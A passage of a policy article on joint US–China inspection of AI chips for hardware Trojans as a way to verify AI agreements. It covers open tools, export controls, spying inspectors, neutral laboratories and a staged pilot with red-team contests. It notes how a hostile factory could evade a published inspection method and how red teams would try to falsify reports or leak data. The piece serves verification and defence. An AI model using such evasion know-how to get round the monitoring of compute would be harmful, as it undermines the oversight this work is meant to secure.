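None of the announced topics includes chip inspection. The exchange on testing models could include it, but both governments would first have to decide whom to send. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that no single American institution is clearly responsible for evaluating advanced models, and that Beijing lacks a clearly empowered evaluator too. Inspecting hardware would also involve intelligence services and export-control officials, who may want different things from the meeting.

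### The case for open tools

Open tools let a government repeat a check with its own staff and instruments. In the Crypto AG case, Argentina had to choose between believing the supplier's mathematician and giving up the machines. With the full design, a published test and its own laboratory, it could have checked the machines itself.

Repeating the analysis also makes disputes more specific. If two laboratories run their own software on the same images and only one reports a Trojan, they can compare the exact cell, the image and the software settings. Engineers can't do this when one side simply says that the other's chip is unsafe.

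Third states could join too. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) already relies on laboratories in many countries, including the United States and China. The laboratories must keep passing proficiency tests, and the organisation sends samples from an investigation to more than one of them.

In 2018, laboratories of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) confirmed Britain's identification of the nerve agent used in an attack in Salisbury. Russia, which Britain blamed, still denied responsibility, but other governments no longer had to take Britain's word for which agent was used. Under an AI treaty, third states could likewise confirm that a circuit had changed without having to say who changed it.

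### What openness could cost

Publishing an AI chip's full design would reveal valuable engineering work and perhaps the factory's methods. Inspectors who promised secrecy would still remember what they learned, and the skills they needed to search for a Trojan would also help their country copy the chip.

Publishing the joint team's inspection method also helps attackers, because a hostile factory can look for changes that the method misses, such as swaps between look-alike cells. But an intelligence service could probably buy the same kind of microscope and discover those swaps anyway. Publication also let other researchers find both the problem and a cheap remedy. The team should therefore publish its general methods and keep secret only what changes from one inspection to the next, such as which chips it will sample.

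Export controls could also hinder joint inspection. American rules generally exempt public information, so engineers can share a published layout freely, but they may need a licence to share an unpublished one, even with a Chinese colleague in the United States. Controls can also cover equipment, and the Match Act, another bill in the same defence package, would further restrict sales of chipmaking tools to China. Any agreement on joint inspection would need explicit exemptions, or engineers could break the law by taking part.

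The United States and China both have synchrotrons and advanced electron microscopes. Many other states have neither, but they could at least check the analysis of the images, which needs only ordinary computers. A state may also distrust a microscope made by its rival, since the microscope's software could conceal a change. The state could test for this by secretly preparing samples with known patterns and checking that the patterns appear correctly in the images.

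The hardest objection to answer is that inspectors may be spies. In 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications. The inspections had a legitimate purpose, but the reports supported Iraq's claim that the inspections were cover for espionage.

Inspectors who found an accidental flaw might also keep it for their own intelligence service instead of reporting it. The treaty should require them to record every serious flaw in a file that both sides receive at the same time. This rule wouldn't stop a determined spy, but inspectors would have no excuse for reporting a flaw to only one government.

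### Limiting what inspectors see

The two sides could disclose only the security module and its connections, and keep the rest of an AI chip secret. This would protect most of the chip's commercial value but leave the decoy problem unsolved. A separate monitoring chip with a fully published design largely avoids that problem.

That chip should use an older manufacturing process, with features of 28 nm or larger. Such a chip is easier to inspect and reveals little about leading AI chips. More factories can make it, so the two sides could order the same design from two countries and compare the chips.

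A joint laboratory would let inspectors use sensitive equipment and files without taking them home. Britain tried something similar with the Chinese company Huawei, which opened a centre in Banbury in 2010 where security-cleared staff examined its products for the British authorities. In 2019, the centre's oversight board said it could give only limited assurance. Huawei's software engineering was poor, and inspectors had trouble confirming that the source code they read matched the software in use. British officials did not attribute the defects to interference by the Chinese state.

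In 2020, Britain ordered Huawei equipment removed from its 5G networks by 2027, after American sanctions restricted the chips Huawei could use. Britain's Huawei evaluation centre shows that a state can study a rival company's products for years and find real problems, but also that access to source code is not enough without reproducible builds, and that a change in the supply chain can undo earlier assurance. A treaty laboratory should therefore belong to both governments and inspect a device again whenever its supplier or manufacturing process changes.

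A neutral host could provide the building for the chip laboratory. Chinese and American experts already meet in third countries, and CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* (2025) describes unofficial talks in Dubai in November 2025. But guarding a laboratory is much harder than hosting a conference, and a neutral location doesn't rule out tampering, since Crypto AG sold rigged cipher machines from Switzerland. The host should control access and keep spare samples, while the two governments guard the samples in use and check the results themselves.

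### From test chips to a working system

The two governments could start without a treaty, using chips that contain no secrets, and move on only when the tools have passed an agreed test. The tests in this table are proposals, and the governments would have to negotiate the exact numbers.

| Stage | What the two sides do | Test they must pass | What exists by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared test chips | Order a small open design and prepare hidden differences for each other's laboratories to find | Each laboratory finds 59 of 59 differences and confirms no false ones after a retest | The Bochum images and software, and the mostly open Baochip-1x |
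| Open red-team contests | Pay outside teams to attack the design, firmware, finished chips and seals | In two contests in a row, no team falsifies a report or steals a secret without detection | Research contests on hardware Trojans, but none for a treaty device |
| Pilot at one site | Monitor a small cluster that runs harmless models while red teams try to cheat and to leak data | The system catches the agreed share of violations and stays within limits on leaks, false alarms and cost | A software simulation of a network gateway, and a British pilot of confidential safety tests |
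| Wider use | Monitor one declared site in each country, then add more | Newly made devices match the approved design, and both sides have practised an update and a dispute | No such system for AI |

The first stage can be cheap, because the two governments could do as the Bochum researchers did and alter design files instead of manufacturing Trojans. Each would prepare the altered files for the other's laboratory, because a government might otherwise tell its own laboratory where to look.

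The figure of 59 comes from a short calculation. If a laboratory finds only 95% of such differences on average, its chance of finding 59 in a row is

0.95<sup>59</sup> ≈ 0.048, or just under 5%

A perfect score is therefore good evidence that the true rate is at least 95%, provided the differences are independent and typical of a real attack. False alarms are harder to measure, because a laboratory would have to inspect about 3,000 clean chips without a mistake to show with similar confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 causes a false accusation. That is too many for a first test, so the retest procedure has to work well from the start.

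The contests should be open to teams from any country and pay well for a successful attack. Intelligence services would probably still keep their best methods for real use, so each government should also attack the device in private before approving it. The contests would serve as a minimum standard.

The pilot needs a limit on false alarms that would also work for the full system. Suppose each monitoring device raises one false alarm a year. A pilot with 100 devices would have about two a week, which a small team could investigate, but a full system with 100,000 devices would have about 274 a day. The governments should work out how many false alarms they could handle at full scale, then divide by the number of devices in the full system to get the limit per device for the pilot.

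Wider use should start at matching sites in both countries, so that each government bears the same burden and risk. If the pilot failed because of the buildings or guards, better chips wouldn't solve the problem. The governments could instead use paired devices for some tasks, or choose a rule that requires less monitoring.

### Who pays

Governments have paid for much of the research on chip inspection, mostly to protect their own equipment. The US military research agency DARPA started a programme on untrusted chips in 2007. IARPA, its counterpart for the intelligence services, later funded work on faster ways to image advanced chips. Germany's national research foundation supports computer security research at Bochum. The British and Norwegian governments ran their information-barrier project themselves.

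Money for verifying AI agreements has come from smaller sources. Cankaya works at a non-profit institute. In 2024, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a philanthropic organisation, invited proposals for work on flexHEG. Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple, who helped write the flexHEG proposal, worked at ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research.

These funders can pay for test chips and contests, but not for a pilot involving two rival governments. Only the governments can grant the export exemptions, let inspectors in and decide what to do if the device reports a violation. As of early December 2026, neither Washington nor Beijing had publicly committed money or staff to a joint chip inspection.
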